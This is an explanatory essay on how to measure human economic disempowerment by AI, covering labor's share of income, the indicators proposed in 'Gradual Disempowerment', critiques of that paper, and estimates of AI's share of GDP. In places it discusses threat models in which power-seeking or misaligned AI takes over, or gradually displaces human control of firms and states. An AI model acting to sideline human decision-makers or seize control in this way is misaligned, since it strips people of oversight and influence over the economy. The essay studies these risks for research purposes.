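# Measuring Human Economic Disempowerment: Labor's Share of Income and AI's Share of GDP

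## What did "Gradual Disempowerment" propose to measure, and why?

Economic disempowerment means people losing the ability to command resources and to steer what an economy does. Some existing statistics are relevant to it, especially labor's share of income. But economists designed that measure to study how workers and owners divide the proceeds of production, and they could assume that both groups were human. That assumption would no longer hold if artificial intelligence (AI) could do most paid work, and a small number of researchers are now studying which statistics would reveal the change.

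Much of the discussion of human economic disempowerment goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit and colleagues released in January 2025. A version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning the same year. Earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI mostly described a sudden takeover by systems that seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* described a slower route without a takeover, in which firms, governments and audiences choose AI over people, one decision at a time, because the AI does the job better or more cheaply. The paper covers culture and the state as well as the economy, but the economic part is the closest to something a statistical office could measure.

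### From wages to influence

The argument starts from the question of why economies serve people at all. People supply most of the labor, so firms have to pay them. People then spend those wages, so firms that ignore what they want lose sales. Nobody in this arrangement has to be benevolent. In its summary of the paper, 80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, lists the things that keep large institutions roughly in line with human interests: votes, consumer demand, and the plain fact that institutions run on human work and thought. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice.)

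If AI can do the work, a firm that keeps people in jobs where AI is cheaper falls behind competitors that use AI, so even reluctant managers switch. Management work may also shift to AI. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI advisers and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. After this happened a few times, the board would stop overruling the AI.

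As wages shrink relative to other income, workers' spending makes up less of total demand, and firms have less reason to cater to it. Politics then feeds back into the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded by taxes on AI profits have little incentive to give citizens a say. The companies earning those profits also have the money to influence lawmakers and public opinion.

None of this requires output to fall. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) modeled an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all economically valuable work given enough computing power. In the long run, output in this model becomes a simple sum of what computing power and people contribute. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labor's share of income tends to zero. A stripped-down version shows why. Let *Q* be the amount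 of computing power, *L* the number of workers, and *h* the computing power that does one worker's job. Then

labor share = *hL* / (*Q* + *hL*).

Labor's share of income is one half when computing power does as much work as people do, and 1% when it does 99 times as much. Between those two points, output grows fiftyfold while the wage stays the same.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off, perhaps richer than ever, while their influence over the economy shrinks. Detecting this requires a new statistic, because growth figures would look good throughout, and figures on poverty or consumption might too. In the harsher case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because other uses of land, energy and materials pay better. Total output could still rise, but hunger and falling living standards would be hard to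 miss.

### Where an AI system's earnings go in the accounts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of an economy's size. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis illustrates it with a kayak maker that buys fiberglass, rubber, aluminum and energy. These are intermediate inputs, meaning they are used up in making something else. The company's value added is its revenue from kayaks minus the cost of these inputs. GDP is the sum of value added across all industries, which avoids counting the fiberglass twice.

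Value added is also income, and it is divided three ways. Employees receive wages and benefits, governments receive taxes on production minus subsidies, and the business and its owners keep the rest, which accountants call gross operating surplus. Labor's share is roughly employees' wages and benefits divided by total value added.

The kayak maker in BEA's example employs one person, who delivers the kayaks. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the company sells $500,000 of kayaks a year, spends $300,000 on inputs and pays its driver $60,000. It could replace the driver with a self-driving van that it owns, or keep an ordinary van and pay an AI company $40,000 a year to drive it. For simplicity, the AI company has no staff or costs.

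| Per year | Human driver | Owned self-driving van | Rented AI driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak maker's value added | $200,000 | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| AI company's value added | none | none | $40,000 |
| Wages and benefits | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Taxes on production | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Operating surplus, both firms | $130,000 | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| Contribution to GDP | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

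GDP is the same in all three cases. The driver's $60,000 has become operating surplus, and the accounts do not identify it as money that an AI system earned. They record it the same way as profit from a better mold or a higher price.

This follows from how the international rulebook for national accounts classifies AI. In *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts endorsed treating AI as a type of computer software, which makes it a fixed asset with an owner. If a farmer buys an autonomous tractor, the accounts record a tractor and treat the AI as one of its features. If a business makes regular payments for AI without a long-term contract, the accounts record the purchase of a service and count the fee among the business's intermediate inputs. The guidance also recommends an "of which" line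 for AI under software, so that countries can separate it from other programs where useful. Even on that line, AI would be recorded as something people own, and an AI system cannot be an employee or an owner in these accounts.

### The list in section 6.2

Kulveit and colleagues put their proposals for measurement in section 6.2 of the paper. For the economy, they begin with a statistic that already exists and ask for four that did not:

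- labor's share of GDP;
- AI's share of GDP, as a category distinct from both labor and capital;
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make;
- the scale of AI spending that no person supervises;
- the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy industries and human-centric ones.

The second item doesn't fit the accounts, which have no such third category. Kulveit later gave a fuller reason for wanting one in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026). Economists separate capital from labor, Kulveit points out, because things and people have so far behaved differently. A tractor makes few decisions and learns no new tasks, while the number of workers cannot double in a month. Advanced AI could multiply like capital and still act and learn like a worker. The distinction was already hard to apply to slave economies, because it is unclear whether an enslaved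 person counts as labor or as capital. Measures of spending would also have a problem if AI systems came to own wealth and had goals of their own, because their purchases ought to count as consumption, which economists have always tied to human wants.

The decision and spending measures are meant to measure control more directly than either share of GDP does. A company could pay its human managers well while they approve whatever the software recommends, and its wage bill would not show how little they decide.

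Section 6.2 also leaves two questions open. The first is how to tell augmentation, where AI extends what a person can do or decide, from displacement, where it takes over the person's role. For example, a loan officer might use AI to screen applications and sometimes reject its advice. Five years later, the officer might still have the job and the salary but never reject the AI's advice. Augmentation would have become displacement during those years, but payroll records would not show when. The second question is where the tipping points lie, beyond which people could not regain their influence.

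"Gradual Disempowerment" gives no formulas, data sources or thresholds for any of its five proposed indicators. It also leaves unclear what makes a decision "major" and whether an advertising algorithm that bids for slots all day counts as unsupervised spending. The list is a request for research, and anyone who wants to build the indicators has to supply the definitions.

### Does losing wages mean losing influence?

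Every measure on the list matters more if the paper is right that people who lose their economic role also lose their influence over the economy. Many readers accept that people could lose their economic role but doubt that they would lose their influence as a result.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Tom Davidson called very rough notes, Davidson doubts that losing wages to AI would disempower humanity as a whole. If AI does all the work and draws no wages, all income goes to capital, which humans own. If AI systems did draw wages, competition might push those down to the cost of running them, since more computing power is quick to build. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the earnings and give the money to people. Davidson agrees that most people could lose out badly, because only a small fraction of them own much capital, but some humans would still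 be in charge. For all of humanity to lose power, Davidson thinks, AI would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people want from it. Davidson guesses that scenarios where everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The objection matters for measurement too. Labor's share would collapse in Davidson's future and in Kulveit's alike, so it cannot tell them apart.

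One answer comes from history. Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), recalls that landed aristocrats owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began and controlled politics besides. Within one or two centuries they were minor players. Millidge gives three reasons:

- The valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and railways.
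- Nobody could invest in the whole economy at once, and most of the growth went to new firms.
- Owners could not capture all the value of a process they did not fully understand, so some of it leaked to others, who built fortunes of their own.

The analogy only partly holds, because it was other humans who overtook the aristocrats. The first two reasons therefore explain why today's rich might lose to tomorrow's rich, which Davidson would accept. Only the leakage could move wealth from humans to AI systems, and that assumes AI agents keep what they gain. A commenter on Millidge's essay similarly argued that aristocrats with a given share of the capital would have done fine if the same share of industrialists and workers had been wholly devoted to enriching them.

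A better reply concedes the point about income and disputes the point about control. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Phil Trammell and Anson Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing the proceeds of AI by how much say they give people over the capital itself. A basic income paid by the state gives very little, a state investment fund somewhat more, and shares in people's own names more again, though all three could pay people the same amount. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors made a similar point from personal experience: "I have very little sense of what my current stocks are doing". The skeptic answered that companies still serve their shareholders reasonably well, which is true, but they do so under courts and regulators that people run. As Kulveit notes, ownership is often a row in a database that a state or company maintains, and it is worth whatever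 those with power are willing to enforce. Losing wages also makes losing capital more dangerous, because someone who lived on dividends and can't find work may go hungry.

The outcome then depends heavily on whether AI systems come to own property themselves. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a case where they do. People and AI each accumulate physical capital, and the AI always respects human property. The human economy's share of the total still shrinks toward zero, because the AI economy grows much faster. Inequality among people may even decline, so a statistical office that tracked only the gap between rich and poor might report an improvement. But the model assumes AI ownership, and Davidson sees no competitive pressure that would bring it about.

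In August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Displaced workers in these scenarios lose their leverage and fade from view, but real workers have tended to organize, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of those whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize more easily than weavers did, and that Europe, China and the United States will probably take different paths. Jedlička does not rule out disempowerment, and allows that it could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived.

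The critique weakens the paper's tone of inevitability more than its proposed mechanism. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Trammell and Ho describe the argument that democracy spread after industrialization partly because factories and cities made workers both valuable and easy to organize. Workers whom nobody needs can still vote, march and riot, but they cannot stop production by staying home. Trammell and Ho are not convinced that this settles the matter, since rich countries already support many people whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. But those transfers come from economies where most voters still work or expect to. Resistance has the best chance of changing the outcome while employers still depend on human labor, and labor's share of income is the oldest available measure of that dependence.

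## What does labor's falling share of income show?

A formula for the labor share shows what makes it fall. Let *W* be pay and benefits per hour, *H* the hours people work, *P* the price of output and *Y* its quantity. Then

labor share = *WH* / *PY* = (*W*/*P*) / (*Y*/*H*).

The right-hand side is real hourly pay divided by output per hour, or labor productivity. The share falls whenever productivity grows faster than real pay, even if pay is growing too. Suppose the share is 52.8%, productivity rises 3% and real pay rises 1%. The new share is 52.8% × 1.01/1.03, or about 51.8%, so about one percentage point of income has shifted from workers to others.

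The formula uses "real" in an unusual sense. It adjusts pay for the prices of what businesses sell, but workers care about the prices of what they buy. These prices can diverge, as they did in 2026.

### A record low

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a quarterly labor share for nonfarm businesses that goes back to 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that this share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, the lowest on record. The 2000 figure comes from a page BLS published in 2017, and BLS revises its historical data, so the eleven-point fall is approximate. According to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr says the share stayed between 60% and 65% for decades before it began to decline in 2001.

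Estimates for recent quarters also get revised. In March, BLS announced that labor's share at the end of 2025 was 53.8%, the lowest ever. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, then reported 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, which was also a record low when it came out, so BLS must have raised the earlier figure in between. The first-quarter figure was later revised to 53.7%. A change of three or four tenths of a point in a single quarter therefore means little. The second-quarter figure has changed less, from BLS's first estimate of 52.9% to 52.8% in September.

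Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew 3.6% and unit labor costs fell 0.7%, both at annual rates, but doesn't give the labor share. The labor share is unit labor costs, which are what businesses pay workers per unit of output, divided by the output price. Unless output prices fell by more than 0.7%, the share probably reached another record low.

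A broader measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which is the same total as GDP but added up from incomes instead of sales. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The comparison with 1929 needs care because the measure leaves out what the self-employed earn, and far more Americans ran their own farms and shops then.

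### Why one country has several labor shares

Kulveit and colleagues cite a labor share that has been stable at around 60%. Most of the gap between that and the official US figures comes from differences in definition. The BLS series covers only businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. It leaves out government, whose measured output consists largely of its employees' pay, and housing, which generates rent and almost no wages. The 49.6% figure covers the whole economy but counts no labor income for the self-employed, and its denominator includes taxes on production, which go to neither workers nor owners. If the work of the self-employed is worth roughly another 6% of income and production taxes take roughly 7%, the share becomes (49.6 + 6) / 93, or about 60%.

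The claim that labor's share is stable is harder to defend. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2024) found that the US share in 2022 was the lowest since the Great Depression, and documented declines in other countries and in many industries. The share has fallen less worldwide than in the US. The International Labour Organization estimated in a May 2025 update that the global share fell from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024.

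Some of the decline depends on accounting choices, and economists dispute how much.

**Self-employment.** A café owner's income is partly pay for work and partly profit, and no record separates them. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) assumes that owners earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that the official treatment of the self-employed produced about a third of the fall in labor's share up to that point.

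**Software and research.** Counting software and research as investment instead of a running cost lowers the measured labor share. For example, a company might have sales of $100 million, no purchased inputs and a payroll of $60 million, of which $20 million goes to programmers writing software for the company's own use. If the accounts treat the software as a running cost, value added is $100 million and the labor share is 60%. If they treat it as an investment, the company has also produced a $20 million asset, so value added is $120 million and the labor share is 50% on the same payroll. The US accounts made this switch for software in 1999 and for research in 2013, and revised earlier years to match. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) attributed essentially the whole long-run US decline to this change. Their result requires assigning all of the added income to capital,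 as the accounts do. An AI model that a company builds for itself has the same effect on the labor share, because the accounts class it as software.

Some of the income that doesn't go to labor only covers depreciation, the replacement of worn-out equipment. If labor's share of gross output falls from 55% to 53% while depreciation rises from 12% to 17% of gross output, labor's share of net output (what is left after depreciation) rises from 62.5% to about 64%. Chips and software wear out or become obsolete quickly, so spending on AI widens the gap between labor's gross and net shares.

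**Equity pay.** Official figures miss much of what employees gain from stock. *Human Capitalists* (Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, 2023) found that counting equity pay reduces the fall in US manufacturing's labor share by about 30%. Most equity pay goes to highly skilled employees, so including it makes workers as a group look better off, but not the typical worker.

These corrections overlap, so adding them up would double-count some of their effects, and none of them explains much of a drop of nearly two percentage points in a single year.

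### Causes older than generative AI

Most of the decline in labor's share since 2000 happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield reviewed the explanations in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022). As equipment prices fell, machines and software took over tasks that people had done. Companies moved labor-intensive production abroad, and the production that remained used more capital per worker. Large firms with few competitors gained the power to raise prices further above cost. Unions shrank, leaving workers with less leverage to claim a share of profits.

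Each explanation has evidence behind it, but Grossman and Oberfield point out that the published estimates, taken together, explain the decline several times over. In a 2014 paper, Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed roughly half of the global decline to cheaper investment goods alone. Some of the explanations describe the same change. A firm that automates well, for instance, may grow, gain market power and stop dealing with a union. Many studies also compare industries or regions that were more exposed to some change with less exposed ones. Such a comparison can show that an exposed industry fell behind the rest, but it can't show what happened to the economy-wide total, because workers and customers move between industries.

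### Does AI explain the recent fall?

The latest drop was sudden. In BLS's figures for the whole business sector, the ratio of unit labor costs to output prices was almost the same in the second quarter of 2025 as in early 2024. Over the next four quarters it fell by about 3%. The formula at the start of this section divides that fall into parts:

| Business sector, year to second quarter of 2026 | Effect on labor share |
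|---|---|
| Output per hour rose | −2.1% |
| Output prices rose faster than consumer prices | −0.9% |
| Hourly pay rose more slowly than consumer prices | −0.2% |
| Total (a fall of 3.2% is about 1.7 percentage points) | −3.2% |

Productivity is the largest item, but its 2.1% growth is ordinary and matches the nonfarm average since 1947, according to BLS. In an ordinary year, real pay would have grown too. Instead, hourly pay rose 3.6% while output prices rose 4.7%, and hours worked edged up. These figures look more like a year in which businesses raised prices faster than pay, rather than one in which they replaced workers en masse. Crosby notes that corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter alone.

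AI may still have lowered labor's share by raising prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff review mostly completed in June and published in November, reports that demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips and other inputs. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because of added AI features, and together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. When higher prices end up as profit, labor's share falls even if no one loses a job. It is unclear how much of the 2026 fall happened this way.

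Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had little effect on jobs and productivity so far. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, its effects on employment are small and mixed, and the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, looked directly for an effect of AI. They took 61 private industries from 1998 to 2023 and classed an industry as AI-intensive if it was in the quarter of sectors where the most firms reported using AI in 2022. They compared how growth changed after 2021 in the AI-intensive industries and in the rest, a method called difference-in-differences. In their baseline estimate, AI-intensive industries gained about 2.1 percentage points a year in total factor productivity, which is output growth that extra labor, equipment and materials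 do not explain. Labor's contribution to growth was about 0.8 points lower, which they read as a sign that AI saves labor.

Their averages show where these estimates come from. All figures are percentage points of annual growth:

| | AI-intensive, to 2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, to 2021 | Others, 2022–23 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 | +2.15 |
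| Output per hour | 2.91 | 2.99 | 1.24 | 0.02 | +1.30 |
| Labor's contribution | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.94 | −0.76 |

Labor's contribution rose in the AI-intensive industries, but it rose much more in the others, which include restaurants, hotels and transport businesses that were rehiring after the pandemic. Likewise, almost all of the estimated gain in output per hour comes from a slump in the other industries. The method assumes that shocks such as the pandemic affected both groups equally, which is hard to believe here.

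Highfill and Samuels also ran an alternative model that ranks sectors by AI use in 2018, which moves finance into the AI-intensive group and education out of it. The productivity effects shrink by more than half and lose statistical significance, though labor's contribution is still lower. Neither version estimates the labor share, and both stop in 2023, when about 4% of firms in the survey behind their data used AI.

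Studies of individual workers are more up to date. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for changes affecting each firm as a whole. Experienced workers' employment held steady, and pay changed much less than employment. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has also risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster.

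Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting those who want a job but have stopped looking did not change the result. Both findings can be true, because graduates work in many occupations and problems in a few of them may not show up in the average.

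Job losses would have to be very large to produce the past year's fall in the labor share. Suppose AI had eliminated 1.5 million white-collar jobs that each would have paid $120,000 a year, including benefits, and businesses produced just as much without them. Workers would lose $180 billion a year in pay, which is about 0.7 percentage points of labor share when nonfarm business output is roughly $24 trillion. That is less than half of the past year's fall and a small part of the fall since 2000. AI has plausibly made it harder for young people to enter some professions, but none of these studies suggests that it has displaced enough labor to explain a record low.

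### Would the labor share warn in time?

Labor's share of income fell for two decades for reasons other than AI, so using it to detect disempowerment by AI will produce false alarms. It could also miss the disempowerment when it happens. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled the transition to human-level AI in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, work consists of tasks of varying complexity, and machines gradually become able to do the harder ones. Automation lowers wages by taking tasks away from people, while investment raises them by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. In simulations that end in full automation, wages rise at first and then collapse.

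A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Let *a* be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, *K* the stock of machines and *L* the number of workers, set at 1. If one task is a poor substitute for another, output can take the form

*Y* = 1 / (*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*),

and labor's share is *Y*(1 − *a*)²/*L*. As machines multiply, human tasks become the bottleneck and wages climb. Near full automation the bottleneck disappears, people compete with machines for the same work, and the wage drops to what a machine earns. In the table, the number of machines doubles at each step.

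| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Labor share | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 100 |
| 60% | 3 | 57% | 142 |
| 70% | 6 | 52% | 212 |
| 80% | 12 | 43% | 319 |
| 90% | 24 | 23% | 363 |
| 100% | 48 | 2% | 69 |

Wages here are at record highs right up to the crash, so they give no warning. The labor share gives an earlier warning because it falls from the second step on. But if the number of machines quadruples at each step, the share rises from 60% to 86%, is still 83% when machines can do nine tenths of all tasks, and then drops to almost nothing. A falling share is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient as a warning. Data on which tasks AI can do would help, though the share of tasks AI does can differ from the share of income it earns.

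A 2026 proposal called "Ghost GDP" tracks how much faster output grows than labor income, which is arithmetically the rate at which the labor share is falling. In the US business sector, the dollar value of output grew about 7.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and labor income grew about 4%, a gap of a little over three points. The name suggests output that no worker is paid for, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The measure is easy to express in dollars, but it has the same main weakness as the labor share, because a rise in oil profits or production taxes would increase it just as replacing workers with machines would.

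## How can AI's share of GDP be measured, and how large is it?

Suppose people do 100 tasks a year for $1 each, and AI then takes over 50 of them at 2 cents each. If customers buy the same tasks as before and people still earn $1 for each of the other 50, total income is now $51. AI companies receive $1 of that, or about 2%, even though AI does half the tasks. Labor's share has fallen only from 100% to about 98%.

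The example assumes that competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost, that customers get the whole saving, that AI companies buy nothing from other firms, and that displaced workers find nothing else to do. If those workers found 50 new tasks at $1 each, AI's share of income would be even smaller, about 1%. Pricing power makes a much bigger difference:

| | AI companies' income | Profit of firms using AI | Wages | AI companies' share | Labor's share |
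|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI costs 2 cents a task and customers get the saving | $1 | $0 | $50 | 2% | 98% |
| AI companies charge 90 cents a task | $45 | $0 | $50 | 47% | 53% |
| AI costs 2 cents a task but customers still pay $1 | $1 | $49 | $50 | 1% | 50% |

An AI company without rivals could charge 90 cents, still undercut human workers, and take almost half of all income. If AI is cheap but the firms that use it face little competition, those firms keep the savings, so labor's share falls by half while the AI companies' share stays tiny.

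AI does half the tasks in every row, so "AI's share of GDP" is ambiguous. It could mean any of these:

- the value added in producing AI, which is $1 or $45 in the example;
- the income of AI's owners, which might also include the $49 that the firms using it gain;
- the contribution of AI investment to GDP growth, which the example leaves out because nobody in it builds a data center;
- the share of work that AI does.

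The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment" is mostly about work. National accounts record money, however, and official efforts have started with value added.

### The official route

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for national accounts, treats AI as a distinct type of software asset. *Digitalisation*, the United Nations' draft of the relevant chapter, advises statisticians to usually record training data separately from the AI program, because the data may have other uses. They can also assume that a program that learns while in use loses value more slowly than ordinary software, because it may last longer. The United Nations wants countries to adopt the new standard in 2029 or 2030.

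A separate line for AI assets in the national accounts would show how much countries invest in AI programs, but it would miss much of how people use them. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that firms often buy AI as a service, and that surveys lump these purchases together with other software. AI also comes built into products such as search engines and office programs. When people use AI for free, the accounts record no household spending. In spring 2025, OpenAI had about 400 million weekly users and 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service. Even perfect records of purchases would miss changes in how work is organized. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to steam power, for which tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not that work had moved into factories.

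The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has planned a satellite account for AI, a supplementary statistic that measures one activity across the standard industries. BEA has produced such accounts for the digital economy (10.0% of GDP in 2022) and the marine economy (1.8%). *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes the steps. Statisticians choose which product categories count as AI production, estimate how much of each category is AI, and then use BEA's tables to calculate the value added, jobs and pay that come from producing that part.

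The hard part is estimating how much of each category is AI. BEA's tables have separate entries for three kinds of powered circular saw blade but none for AI. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. A federal survey asked companies about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 reported some spending, but the questions have not been consistent since. There are also no official price indexes for AI products. BEA could buy private data or use the financial reports of companies such as Nvidia, but new government surveys would take many years.

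Even a complete account would measure only the production of AI, not the benefits of using it. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak 2025), an earlier BEA paper, gives the example of a software company that pays $25 to use an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The AI provider's value added is $25 and the software company's is $75. If the code generator saved the company $40 in wages, that gain would be hidden in the company's profit, just as the driver's wages are hidden in the kayak example.

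In June 2026 BEA's director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics within the year on the size of the American AI economy, including data center construction, algorithm development and energy use. In late November BEA still listed them as planned for 2026, so no official figure existed yet. The statistics may appear under another name, because a September executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and BEA now writes of the "SI economy".

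### AI as an economy of its own

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated the value of AI computing without waiting for official data. They calculated how many hours AI chips run from projections of AI data centers' electricity use, data on which chips the centers contain, and the known power draw of each type of chip. They then multiplied those hours by the price of renting each chip. The result is $37 billion of computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

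Many companies run their own chips, so much of this money is never paid as rent. The 2025 total is what it would cost to rent 10.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips all year at about $2.30 an hour each. A separate estimate, based on chip sales, covers the whole world. Korinek and McKelvey find that the two estimates agree after adjusting for this difference in coverage.

Spending understates how much more AI people are getting, because its price has collapsed. Korinek and McKelvey built a price index from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose among many models. They tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance and found that the price of a given amount of text fell by about 97% a year, to one thirty-fifth. Answers also got about 2.2 times longer each year, which used up some of the saving. The price of an answer therefore fell to about one sixteenth (35 / 2.2 ≈ 16),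 a drop of 94%. Since quantity is spending divided by price,

growth in inference output = 2.42 / (1/16) ≈ 39-fold a year.

Inference means running AI models to produce answers or actions. Output from training, the process of building models, grew almost ninefold a year because physical computing roughly tripled and better methods nearly tripled the output from each unit of computing.

Korinek and McKelvey get from these figures to "AI GDP" by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island. Electricity and human labor are imports from the human economy. Chips and data centers are also imports, but they count as investment on the island too, so their net contribution to AI GDP is zero. The inference that the island sells to people is an export. Training and any AI used to help develop other AI stay on the island as investment in "model capital".

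| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Less electricity | −2.3 | −5.9 | −11.9 |
| Less human labor | −1.9 | −4.7 | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

In 2025, AI GDP was about 0.8% of US GDP, which was a little over $30 trillion. This made AI GDP about as large as the revenue of US passenger airlines.

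The 0.8% figure is a ratio between two economies, like Canada's GDP compared with America's, and not a share of a total. AI GDP includes free chatbot answers, valued at the same estimated price as paid ones. It excludes the wages of AI engineers and the profits of chip designers, which US GDP includes. Subtracting 0.8% from 100% therefore doesn't give the human share. Because it leaves out wages, AI GDP is closer to the gross income of the owners of the models and computing power than to the value added of the AI industry. An official account that includes data center construction could be much larger.

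Several inputs are guesses. Korinek and McKelvey assume that computing is split equally between training and inference, based on anecdotal evidence, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing. The split has little effect on the dollar figure. With the rest of their method unchanged, raising inference's share of computing from 30% to 70% increases AI GDP in 2025 only from $233 billion to $268 billion. But the split strongly affects quality-adjusted growth, because inference output grows much faster than training output. The markup has a bigger effect on the dollar figure, and raising it from 1.5 to 2 gives about $306 billion.

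That adjusted growth is about 27-fold in each of 2024 and 2025, which brings AI GDP in 2025 to $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, roughly the size of the whole US economy. In the 100-task example, AI earns 2% of income but produces half of all output if its 50 tasks are valued at the old price of $1. Nobody would have bought close to $31 trillion of AI at 2023 prices, so the figure reflects how fast AI got cheaper more than its place in the economy. The figure also relies on benchmark scores, and a model that does twice as well on a test may not be worth twice as much to a business, since many people use a powerful model for something a weak one could do.

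Computer chips similarly improved enormously for decades, but their share of GDP stayed modest because prices fell nearly as fast. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually break this pattern because it can replace labor. Once buyers compare AI's price with human wages instead of with last year's models, the price may stop falling so fast, and AI's share of GDP, measured in dollars, could then rise abruptly.

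Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, whose sales are part of the economy the paper measures. According to the paper's disclosure, he did the research as part of his academic work and a fellowship at the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, Import AI, that Korinek did most of it before joining the company.

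### Does AI account for a third of US growth?

AI's share of GDP can be below 1% even if AI accounts for a large part of GDP growth, as PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) claims. Such claims are usually based on investment in data centers and chips, which Korinek and McKelvey exclude from their definition of AI GDP. Growth also depends on how much spending rises, not on how large it is. If companies spent the same huge sum on data centers every year, that spending would contribute nothing to growth.

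Estimates of AI's share of GDP depend heavily on how they treat imports. GDP adds up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, and subtracts imports. When an American company buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, so GDP stays the same. An estimate that counts the investment but doesn't subtract the imports overstates AI's contribution to US GDP growth.

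It also matters which quarter one picks. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third. Suppose that AI investment added 1.6 percentage points in both quarters before subtracting imports, and that three quarters of it was imported (the 1.6 is invented):

| AI's part of US growth | Second quarter | Third quarter |
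|---|---|---|
| Imports ignored | 73% | 37% |
| Imports subtracted | 18% | 9% |

The same investment boom accounts for anything from nearly three quarters of growth to less than a tenth.

The three-quarters import share comes from Furman (2026), *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. It combines import shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and only about 10% for construction. Furman puts total spending on data centers and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman found that the increase raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Since the boom began in mid-2024, this amounts to little more than a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year.

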